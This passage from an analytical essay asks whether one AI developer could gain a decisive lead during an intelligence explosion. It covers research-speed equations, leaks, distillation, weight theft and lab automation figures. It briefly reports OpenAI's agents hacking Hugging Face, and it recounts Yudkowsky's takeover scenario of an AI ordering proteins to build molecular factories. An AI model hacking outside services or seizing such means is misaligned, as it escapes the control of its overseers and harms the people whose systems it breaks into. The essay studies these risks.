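| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Such bottlenecks shrink a leader's advantage. Suppose a leader's AI works 1,000 times faster than people and a rival's works only ten times faster. If both can speed up 90 percent of the work, the leader finishes projects less than twice as fast as the rival, even though its AI is a hundred times faster.

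The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The first two correspond roughly to f and s. Under Amdahl's law, the bottlenecks are very strong because every project needs a fixed amount of the slow work. If researchers can partly replace slow work with more of the fast kind, the gain is larger. The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that allows such replacement, gives a speedup of s^f. With f at 0.9 and an AI 100 times faster, the speedup is about 63, compared with 9.2 under Amdahl's law, and it has no upper limit as s grows.

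People can be a bottleneck too. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory with one leader and a team. AI makes research cheaper, so the laboratory does more of it, but AI also takes over some of the team's work. One person with AI can replace the whole team only if none of the team's tasks needs a human. With Fourie's central figures, teams never shrink if more than about 7 percent of tasks need people.

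Algebra and theoretical computer science are well below that threshold, judging by how little physical work their papers involve, while organic chemistry is far above it. The two major proofs of 2026 therefore come from the fields where one mind can most easily replace a team. Fourie found no detectable effect of AI on team size in preprints up to the end of 2025, but few researchers were using AI agents by then. Capable robots could also take over much of the physical work that only people do in the model.

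A better mind can sometimes remove a bottleneck that a faster one would have to wait through. If the slow tenth of a project consists of ten rounds of experiments, and better judgement cuts them to two, the upper limit on the project's speedup rises from ten times to 50 times. A good simulation can replace some experiments entirely. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, can often predict a protein's shape in minutes, where laboratory work might take months.

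In the most explosive scenario in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an AI learns to predict protein shapes and orders custom proteins from online laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip plants. Yudkowsky wrote this seven years before AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem. No molecular factories have followed, but AlphaFold is a specialised tool, and a general AI might do more with the same ability.

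Finding such shortcuts depends on the world as well as on the mind looking for them. If doctors want to know whether a drug is safe to take for five years, a superintelligence might find an early warning sign that predicts the answer. If there is no such sign, even a superintelligence would have to wait while people take the drug for five years.

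## How a head start grows during a takeoff

A better AI can help build the next one, which is not usually true of a better drug. The second premise of the argument for a lone winner is that this feedback would make the leader's advantage grow. That depends on whether the research workforce added by better AI makes up for the increasing difficulty of finding each further improvement.

### Closing the loop

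In the research equation, dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), the number of researchers L comes from outside, since a company raises it by hiring. Once AI does all the research, L depends on the technology itself. Both Chan and colleagues and Ord model this by letting the workforce grow in proportion to software quality, A. If C is the company's computing power, then

L = C × A

If new software can do a researcher's work with half the computing power, A has doubled and the same computers can run twice as many researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

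dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, δC^λA^(λ−β). Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies this rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. It stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Ord uses the letter r differently, for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which we can call p. Both r and p equal 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same threshold, but they differ elsewhere. For example, when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, r is 5 and p is 1.4.

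A high r has no such effect while people still do the research. The history of computer chips implies an r of about 5, but progress did not take off, because chips did not replace the engineers who designed them.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, so the best guess is that full automation would make progress accelerate. But the 90 percent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes the possibility that progress would fade.

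Chan and colleagues describe several ways these figures could be wrong. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and some software ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help mainly at large scale. The analysis may therefore attribute to research some progress that came from more chips, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, which would make r too low. Counting authors could bias the result either way, because people outside a subfield also contribute to it.

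The average of the central estimates for λ is 1.40, which is suspiciously high. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times faster, but duplicated work should mean that progress at most doubles. Growth in computing power might explain part of the discrepancy.

The value of λ matters because r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and find that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. If λ were 0.75 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.54, and the same acceleration would take about 30 months.

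An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also concludes that r is probably above 1. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, which is likely faster than research effort has grown. It also infers the effect of AI researchers from the history of human ones, so it is not fully independent of the later analysis.

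### Two projects three months apart

Suppose that two projects have equal computing power and follow the same course, with one three months ahead of the other. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling of software quality, which is a recent estimate of the current pace. With λ − β at 0.39, each doubling takes 2^−0.39, or about 76 percent, as long as the one before. The second therefore takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth only about 15 days. Nine doublings take

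4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17.2 months

By then the leader's software is 2^9, or 512, times as good as when it started. The follower is where the leader was at 14.2 months. If growth is steady within each doubling, the follower has completed about 5.147 doublings, so its software is 2^5.147, or 35.4, times as good as at the start. The leader's software is therefore about 14 times as good as the follower's.

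| Months since the leader started | Leader's software quality | Follower's software quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 59 | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| 17.2 | 512 | 35.4 | 14 |

The lead stays at three months, but the ratio of the leader's software quality to the follower's rises from 1.6 to 14, mostly in the last few months. If software quality doubled every 4.5 months, the ratio would stay at 1.6. If r were below 1 and each doubling took about 32 percent longer than the last, the ratio would fall to 1.3 after 17.2 months and keep shrinking towards 1.

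The result is also sensitive to the size of the lead. A one-month lead would produce a ratio of only 3.4 after 17.2 months, so leaks that let the follower catch up by two months would remove most of the gap. More computing power, however, would lengthen the lead in months. With software of the same quality, a project with twice as many chips would progress 1.7 times as fast if λ is 0.75 and 2.6 times as fast if λ is 1.40.

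This example probably starts too slowly, because it assumes that progress on the first day of full automation is no faster than it is now. Forethought argues that a developer could soon run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump at the start. If the jump made everything ten times faster, the leader would finish its nine doublings in about seven weeks. A rival three months behind would not yet have automated its research, and the leader's software would be more than 600 times as good as the rival's. Trammell's limit on how much research can run in parallel could make the jump much smaller.

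These ratios measure software quality, not power. A ratio of 14 means that, on equal computers, the leader can run 14 times as many AI researchers of the same ability. It doesn't mean the leader has 14 times as much money, territory or influence, and if the researchers got in one another's way, they would make fewer than 14 times as many discoveries.

Ord adds that the choice of scale can change what growth looks like. Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence with which to choose between them.

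### The time around the loop

However many doublings we add to the example, together they never take more than 18.75 months. The equation therefore predicts infinitely good software before the end of the second year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen, and in his paper he asks what would stop it.

Ord argues that real feedback comes in steps. A microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker only after the sound has crossed the room, and an AI can help to build its successor only after its developer has finished training it. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so capability stays finite throughout that period, however large the improvements are.

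Growth would become infinite at a particular date only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough. An old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how this could happen. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, which doubles their own speed, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if the generations lasted one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and growth would not become infinite at any date.

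Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take only seconds, as when an agent rewrites its own instructions, but they improve a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

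A minimum generation time still allows extremely fast growth. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the rate kept rising this way, it would eventually outpace any exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, which Ord considers dangerous.

It helps to measure a lead in generations. If each generation takes three months, a rival three months behind is one generation behind, and the capability gap is the improvement that one generation brings. If generations shorten to one month, the same rival is three generations behind. So the gap can grow because generations get shorter or because each one brings a larger improvement.

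Ord suggests that an explosion might go through phases. Growth would first accelerate as AI shortened the generation time. Once that time reached its minimum, growth could continue as a much faster exponential, and eventually it would level off near some ceiling. In the example above, suppose that growth stopped accelerating at one doubling every 15 days. The ratio between the projects would climb to about 64 over the next three months and then hold steady. When the leader reached its ceiling, the follower would begin to close the gap, and if both had the same ceiling it would arrive three months later, so the leader would have a limited time to use its advantage.

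The projects might have different ceilings. Ord points out that an explosion could stall well short of the limits of intelligence because of the kind of chip or algorithm used, or because training data is missing. A follower that started from a different design could then end up more capable than the leader.

### More labour or more intelligence

Ord also objects that equations like the one above do not describe an intelligence explosion. If A measures efficiency, doubling it gives a company twice as many AI researchers but doesn't make them more intelligent, which he calls a labour explosion. He treats this as a rough lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful.

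Chan and colleagues try to account for intelligence by assuming that a more capable model is worth proportionally more researchers. They call this assumption questionable, and it could greatly underestimate the value of added capability. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, a small gain in ability might be worth more than any number of copies of the weaker model.

A leader that gained only more labour might still miss ideas that a rival with fewer copies of a different model would find. A lead in intelligence would be harder for the rival to offset.

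### Computing power, data and training time

A shortage of experiments could also slow software progress. Researchers have to test their ideas on computers, and new software doesn't provide more of them. Suppose a useful test needs at least 1 percent of the computing power of a company's largest training run. If the company uses as much computing power for tests as for that run, it can do at most 100 tests in the same period. More efficient software doesn't raise this limit if the company uses the efficiency to train a better model, because the tests have to become more demanding too.

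Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in this way. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions, but an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August. Available computing power had also grown significantly, so we can't tell from the record how much faster research would go on a fixed number of chips. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

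Data is probably a smaller obstacle for AI research than for other fields. Chan and colleagues project that after 2028 the internet will not supply enough new text to sustain even the current rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, models can produce their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. An AI researcher can also change a training program and measure the result. Results come more slowly in biology, so a leader's knowledge of it might improve much more gradually than its software.

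Training time is the clearest example of a long generation. The largest runs can take three months or more, while the later doublings in the worked example take less than a month. Doublings could come that fast with such long runs only if each new model were several doublings better than the last, or if developers improved models without retraining them from scratch. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement made after training often helped as much as using five times as much computation in training, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times more. More efficient training would also shorten each run. Neither method can keep shortening the time forever, and there is little direct evidence about where the limits are.

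Companies may also interrupt the loop themselves. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. At today's pace, a leader that pauses for two weeks loses about a tenth of a doubling. Near the end of the worked example, it would lose almost a whole doubling, so pausing for safety would set the leader back more just when its AI was most powerful.

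### How far the loop has closed

AI already does a large part of the work at the leading companies. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. That August, AI led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1 percent early in the year. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on ratings by its own model, Claude.

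OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November with new estimates of how often agents completed researchers' tasks without help:

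| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, because the mix of tasks changed over the period. Success also varied greatly by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

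In October, each OpenAI researcher's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days for every calendar day, according to The Rundown AI. If those days were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI's research workforce would have grown almost sevenfold. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep up with measures like this. Its researchers complained of poor judgement and "AI slop", and they credited people with the ideas they described from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a small sign of AI contributing ideas as well as labour.

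The best outside evidence on overall speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. After its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it.

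If software quality also doubled twice as fast, a three-month lead would give the same advantage as a six-month lead did before. In the worked example, the starting ratio would be 2.5 instead of 1.6. But a rival that automated its research to the same extent would get the same speedup, so the lead would still be three months, with each month worth more.

A twofold speed-up doesn't show that r is above 1. People still choose the goals and do much of the most important work, and METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the central parts of training. By Amdahl's law, a company that automated half of its work could double its speed and then get no faster. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are still too small for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

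Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. A difference this small is harmless, but rivals and governments would need better information to notice a growing lead.

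### What researchers and forecasters expect

Chan and colleagues include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and say that people should take the possibility of full automation in that time seriously. One of their reasons is that the length of the tasks AI can complete, which METR measures by how long a person would need, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by the middle of 2028 AI could carry out research projects that would take a person several months.

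Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that such projections rest on tidy benchmark tasks. He compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time. The projections based on METR's measure were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The projection in *AI 2027*, a well-known fast-takeoff scenario, was more than 100 times too high for both. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

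A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every three months, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by only about 15 months. The slower growth is a more serious objection because it would lengthen the delay every year. But it was observed over only a few months, while researchers were changing the tasks they gave to AI.

People also disagree about what the current figures mean. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that a team can produce much more code without speeding up its research nearly as much. When code becomes easier to produce, a team may test ideas that it would once have dismissed, and most of those will be less valuable than the ones it would have tested anyway. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a more optimistic assessment from METR, which found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further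 acceleration over the next year.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A leader that slowed down alone would lose part of its lead, while an agreement that slowed everyone would also reduce the advantage each month of lead gave.

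A growing lead might be hard to recognise in time to make such an agreement. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion, and when r is close to the threshold, a small error in estimating it reverses the forecast. In the worked example, the leader's software is 2.5 times as good as the follower's after a year and 14 times as good just over five months later.

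## How long a leader can keep its ideas to itself

A leader's advantage can shrink if rivals copy what it discovers. The third premise of the argument for a lone winner is that rivals do not get the leader's ideas in time. People disagreed about this long before there were AI companies to copy, and the companies' record since then has settled part of the disagreement.

### The dispute over local and shared improvement

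In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI's improvements would stay inside the system that made them. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky thought they mostly would. Developers at the time built AI on many different designs, and nobody sold ready-made knowledge that could be added to a new system. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but not what another chess program had learned from them. Even two AIs running the same program would each form their own concept of an apple when they first saw one, and translating between the two concepts would take work.

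Yudkowsky expected the same problem with improvements to an AI's code. An AI could modify itself far more easily than it could sell the modification to a system with a different design. Some abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm, might be worth trading, but only a few algorithms ever caught on widely. He made one exception, for AIs of the same family that someone had designed to exchange what they learned. An AI that could understand and install improvements from an AI with a different design would already be able to do AI research, so this kind of trade could happen only if the takeoff did not start until many such AIs existed.

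Hanson answered in a post called *Shared AI Wins*. He wrote that new technologies first appear in many different styles and then converge. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail are early styles that lost out. Once developers settle on a standard, they can share improvements, and anyone who sticks with an odd design tends to fall behind. He also thought that AI would need a huge amount of content as well as a good design, which favoured groups that pooled their content over loners who started from scratch. His example was Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand.

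Hanson was right about convergence. Nearly all leading language models now use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and any company that learns of an improvement to it can benefit. But Cyc contributed almost nothing to these models. They learned their content from enormous amounts of raw text, though Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture would be enough.

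Yudkowsky's description fits what happens inside individual models better. Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights, but this generally works only if both started from the same partly trained model. When a company builds a model on a new design, it usually trains it from scratch. So most of what each system has learned stays within that system, even though ideas about how to build AI have spread between companies. Yudkowsky allowed for an exception among instances of the same model, so a leader gets the full benefit of sharing internally, while its rivals benefit only from what leaks out.

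Yudkowsky added that sharing among AIs would do little for people, because their brains cannot install the improvements. He compared humans in such an economy to a country that cannot adopt any of the new technologies. If he is right, sharing could keep a single AI from gaining a decisive advantage and still leave people behind.

### Public and hoarded innovations

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could pull ahead of everyone without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Many people find such a lead implausible because it seems to require that much invention. In Kokotajlo's model, every project chooses which of its innovations to publish, and can use all the public innovations plus its own private ones. The project with the largest private stock can therefore use the most innovations, even if the others together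 invent far more.

Suppose that all projects draw on 50 new public innovations a year, while the leader keeps secret 12 of its own and each of ten rivals keeps secret 10 of theirs.

| Time | Leader can use | Each rival can use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 3 years | 186 | 180 | 6 |
| 5 years | 310 | 300 | 10 |

Together, the ten rivals produce 100 innovations a year, more than eight times as many as the leader. But they don't share them, so each rival can use only its own 10, and the leader moves further ahead every year.

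After five years, though, the leader has only about 3 percent more innovations to use than a rival, which would match its 310 two months later. Kokotajlo points out that the model leaves out the effect of innovations on the pace of research, an effect that would widen the gap. If each project starts with 100 innovations and the number it hoards each year grows in proportion to the number it can use, the gap after five years is about 36 innovations instead of 10.

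Cooperation among the rivals would change the result much more. If just two rivals pool their private findings, they can use 70 innovations a year, compared with the leader's 62. They stay ahead even if a third of their 20 findings duplicate one another. If all ten rivals pool theirs, they have up to 150 a year. The rivals could also stop publishing, which would cut the leader off from part of the 50 published innovations it uses each year.

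Kokotajlo considers such a coalition harder to form than a trade embargo, because AI progress comes largely from rare individuals talking face to face. That argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because companies whose AI agents do much of the research could merge code and experimental records without getting their best people into one room. They would still have to trust one another and stop thousands of employees from leaking the shared findings to the leader. Kokotajlo also replies that a successful coalition is just another project that could gain a decisive advantage. That is a fair point, but a coalition whose members can outvote one another is much less like a lone winner than a single company is.

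Leaks limit how far the leader can pull ahead. Suppose that everyone obtains each hoarded innovation one year after its discovery. The leader then has exclusive use of only the 12 innovations it made in the past year, and each rival of its own 10, so the gap stays at 2 however long the race lasts. If AI makes research ten times as fast but leaks still take a year, the leader holds 120 exclusive innovations to each rival's 100, and the gap is 20. If leaks also become ten times as fast, the gap returns to 2. The size of the leader's advantage therefore depends on whether leaks speed up along with research.

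Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to rise only a little, because they depend on people and institutions that will not speed up tenfold. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Partly for this reason, he gave a chance of 30 percent or more that a single project could gain a decisive advantage even in a fairly gradual takeoff, though he wrote that he was not very confident.

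### What it costs to hoard

A project that keeps its inventions to itself gives up the money it could earn by selling them. Rivals that sell theirs can spend the revenue on chips and staff, so in a fast-growing economy a secretive project might fall behind despite its better ideas. Kokotajlo answers that investors and parent companies will tolerate years of losses. When he wrote, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. That tolerance might be enough if the takeoff is short. But if AI makes the rest of the economy grow very quickly, backers who could afford to fund the leading project one year may be too poor to do so two years later. A government would have less trouble funding it, since it could tax the growth.

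Companies avoid most of this cost by selling the use of a model while keeping secret how they made it. Outsiders still gain a great deal from this. On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a decades-old problem about connecting the points of a network as cheaply as possible. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that they credited OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with generating all the main ideas. A rival company that bought the same access could use the model to help with its own AI research, unless OpenAI stopped it.

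### Six ways for ideas to escape

Published papers would spread faster than they do now, because a rival's agents could read about a new method within minutes and start testing it the same day. The delay before rivals try a published method might shrink about as much as research sped up. But companies can choose not to publish, and Kokotajlo imagines the leading ones stopping early in the takeoff while they continue to read everyone else's work. They have already become selective about what they release. Anthropic and OpenAI publish mathematical proofs in full, but Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to avoid helping its competitors.

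Companies also delay some results. On 27 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had specific information about a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes, which the AI labs would soon release. Cryptography announcements followed six days later, quite possibly the ones he meant. Rivals who heard the rumour could not copy the method, but they learned that the problem was worth attacking.

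Staff who change employers carry ideas that nobody has written down. If AI makes research ten times faster, people will not change jobs ten times faster too. An engineer who takes three months to move today arrives with knowledge that is three months out of date. With research moving ten times faster, her knowledge would be out of date by the equivalent of 30 months at today's pace. She might also know less to begin with, because AI agents would have done most of the work. But a rival with good agents might need only her rough account of what succeeded, and could let the agents work out the details.

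A rival can also use distillation, which means sending the leader's model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. Distillation could speed up along with AI research, because software does nearly all the work and a rival can start on the day the leader releases the model. The leader can prevent it by not releasing the model. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers it a real possibility that a leader would do this in a fast takeoff, and suggests a law requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. She wants to stop one company from having sole use of a very powerful AI, but such a law would also let rivals distill the model, within whatever limits the company could enforce.

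Theft is harder to predict. Stealing a method takes spies who understand it, and Kokotajlo's argument about human institutions applies to them. A thief who wants a model's weights only has to break in and copy them. Better AI would help thieves break in and help the leader keep them out, so it isn't clear which side would gain more. The thief would get the leader's whole AI workforce at once, but only as it was on the day of the theft. To keep up after that, the thief would need enough computing power to run the stolen model as a researcher, or would have to break in again.

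Rivals gain the most from open models, since they can continue training them. How soon they get one depends on when a company near the front decides to release its model openly. AI could shorten the training and the safety tests, but it would not give the company more reason to release the model. An open developer close to a decisive advantage would have an obvious reason to stop releasing its best model, and a government might forbid the release.

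Secrecy cannot stop rivals from rediscovering the leader's ideas independently. Rediscovery speeds up exactly as much as the rival's own research does. If a rival would have found an idea three months after the leader, and both now work ten times faster, the rival finds it about nine days after the leader. If only the leader has automated its research, the rival still takes three months. Rediscovery therefore helps rivals who are already close to the leader stay close, but does little for those who are far behind.

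### How large the leads are

The lead of closed models over open ones is the easiest to measure, because outsiders can test both. Researchers usually measure how much earlier a closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of the tasks that models can complete. For narrower skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The newest estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

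| Comparison | Period or date | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability | To October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
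| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Chinese and US models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, a capable open reasoning model appeared within four months, though it did not fully catch up. Since then, the lag in general ability has stayed at around three or four months, with no clear trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the rise from the October 2025 measurement slight, and Raschka's figure of 93 days is again close to three months. Raschka's figure is only for the best open model, and Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days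 behind on the same date.

The figures also change with each release. Mozilla reports that the gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index was five points on 1 September, down from an average of eight earlier in the year. It also estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would take the lead in about 11 months. That is unlikely, partly because many open developers learn from closed models, and a single strong closed release would be enough to change the trend.

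An open model can trail closed models by only a few months and still be well behind the best one. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The lag measures how long rivals took to match an older model, and nobody can know how long they will take to match today's best until they do. By 1 September, an open model had come within two points of Fable 5 on a slightly revised version of the index.

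Most of these comparisons cover released models, but companies use their newest models internally first. If a company has a model for two months before releasing it, an open rival that matches it four months after release is six months behind the company's own researchers. The lag is also longer in cybersecurity than in general ability, and a lead in cybersecurity would matter in a conflict.

The leading US companies are closer to one another. Cotra wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and brought Google closer to the front than it had been since February.

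It is harder to tell how long a model stays ahead when access to it is restricted. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find serious flaws in a wide range of important software. Few outsiders could test it, so there is no precise date on which a competitor matched it. Cotra cites its ability to find such flaws in the same essay where she puts the three companies within a few months of each other, which suggests that its lead was no longer than that. A company that told nobody about a model could have a longer lead without anyone else noticing.

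These leads are short compared with a takeoff of several years, in which rivals could copy one generation of AI before the leader had finished many more. But they are about as long as the three-month lead in the example of two projects, which produced a large gap only because research accelerated. A lead of a few months could therefore be harmless or very dangerous, depending on how much research accelerates. The record also comes entirely from a period when the leaders sold most of their best models and people still made the main research decisions. An AI that did all the research could change both of these conditions.

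### Two proofs in four hours

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

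The releases were 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Anthropic showed that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

e^(c(log n)^(4/3))

where c is some positive constant. OpenAI's result has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still enough to prove the conjecture.

OpenAI probably did not copy its proof from Anthropic. It would have had little reason to publish a weaker result if it had started from Anthropic's stronger one. OpenAI also released about 440,000 lines of Lean code, six times as many as Anthropic, which would have been a lot to produce from scratch in under four hours. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026) describes the two proofs as independent. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, though, since both compress the problem in a highly nontrivial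 way and finish with diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

The simplest explanation is rediscovery. Two companies with similar models, trained on much the same mathematics, found related solutions to a problem that had been open for 47 years. Aaronson also credits both with the recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain puzzles take to solve, so their results overlapped more than once. If the same happens in AI research, a leader could keep an idea perfectly secret and still lose exclusive use of it.

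But the 3 hours and 47 minutes are only the time between the two publications, and the discoveries may have been much further apart. OpenAI could have had its proof for weeks and released it once Anthropic's appeared. Or Anthropic could have had its proof for weeks and hurried to publish because it suspected that a competitor was close. Famous problems also attract many researchers at once. A rival may not be looking for a small trick that makes training 5 percent cheaper, because it isn't a known problem with a prize attached.

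Anthropic's proof came from an internal research version of Claude. Outsiders learned what that model could do because Anthropic chose to publish the result. If Anthropic had used the model only to improve its own training, they might have learned nothing.

### Ideas without chips

A rival that obtains every idea still needs computers to use them. A file can cross the world in hours, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Suppose a rival learns everything the leader knows on the same day but has only a fifth as many chips. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, as Forethought estimated, the rival must wait about 14 months before it can train today's leading model as quickly as the leader can now. If efficiency doubled every month, the wait would fall to just over two months, but the leader would still have five times the computing power for later work.

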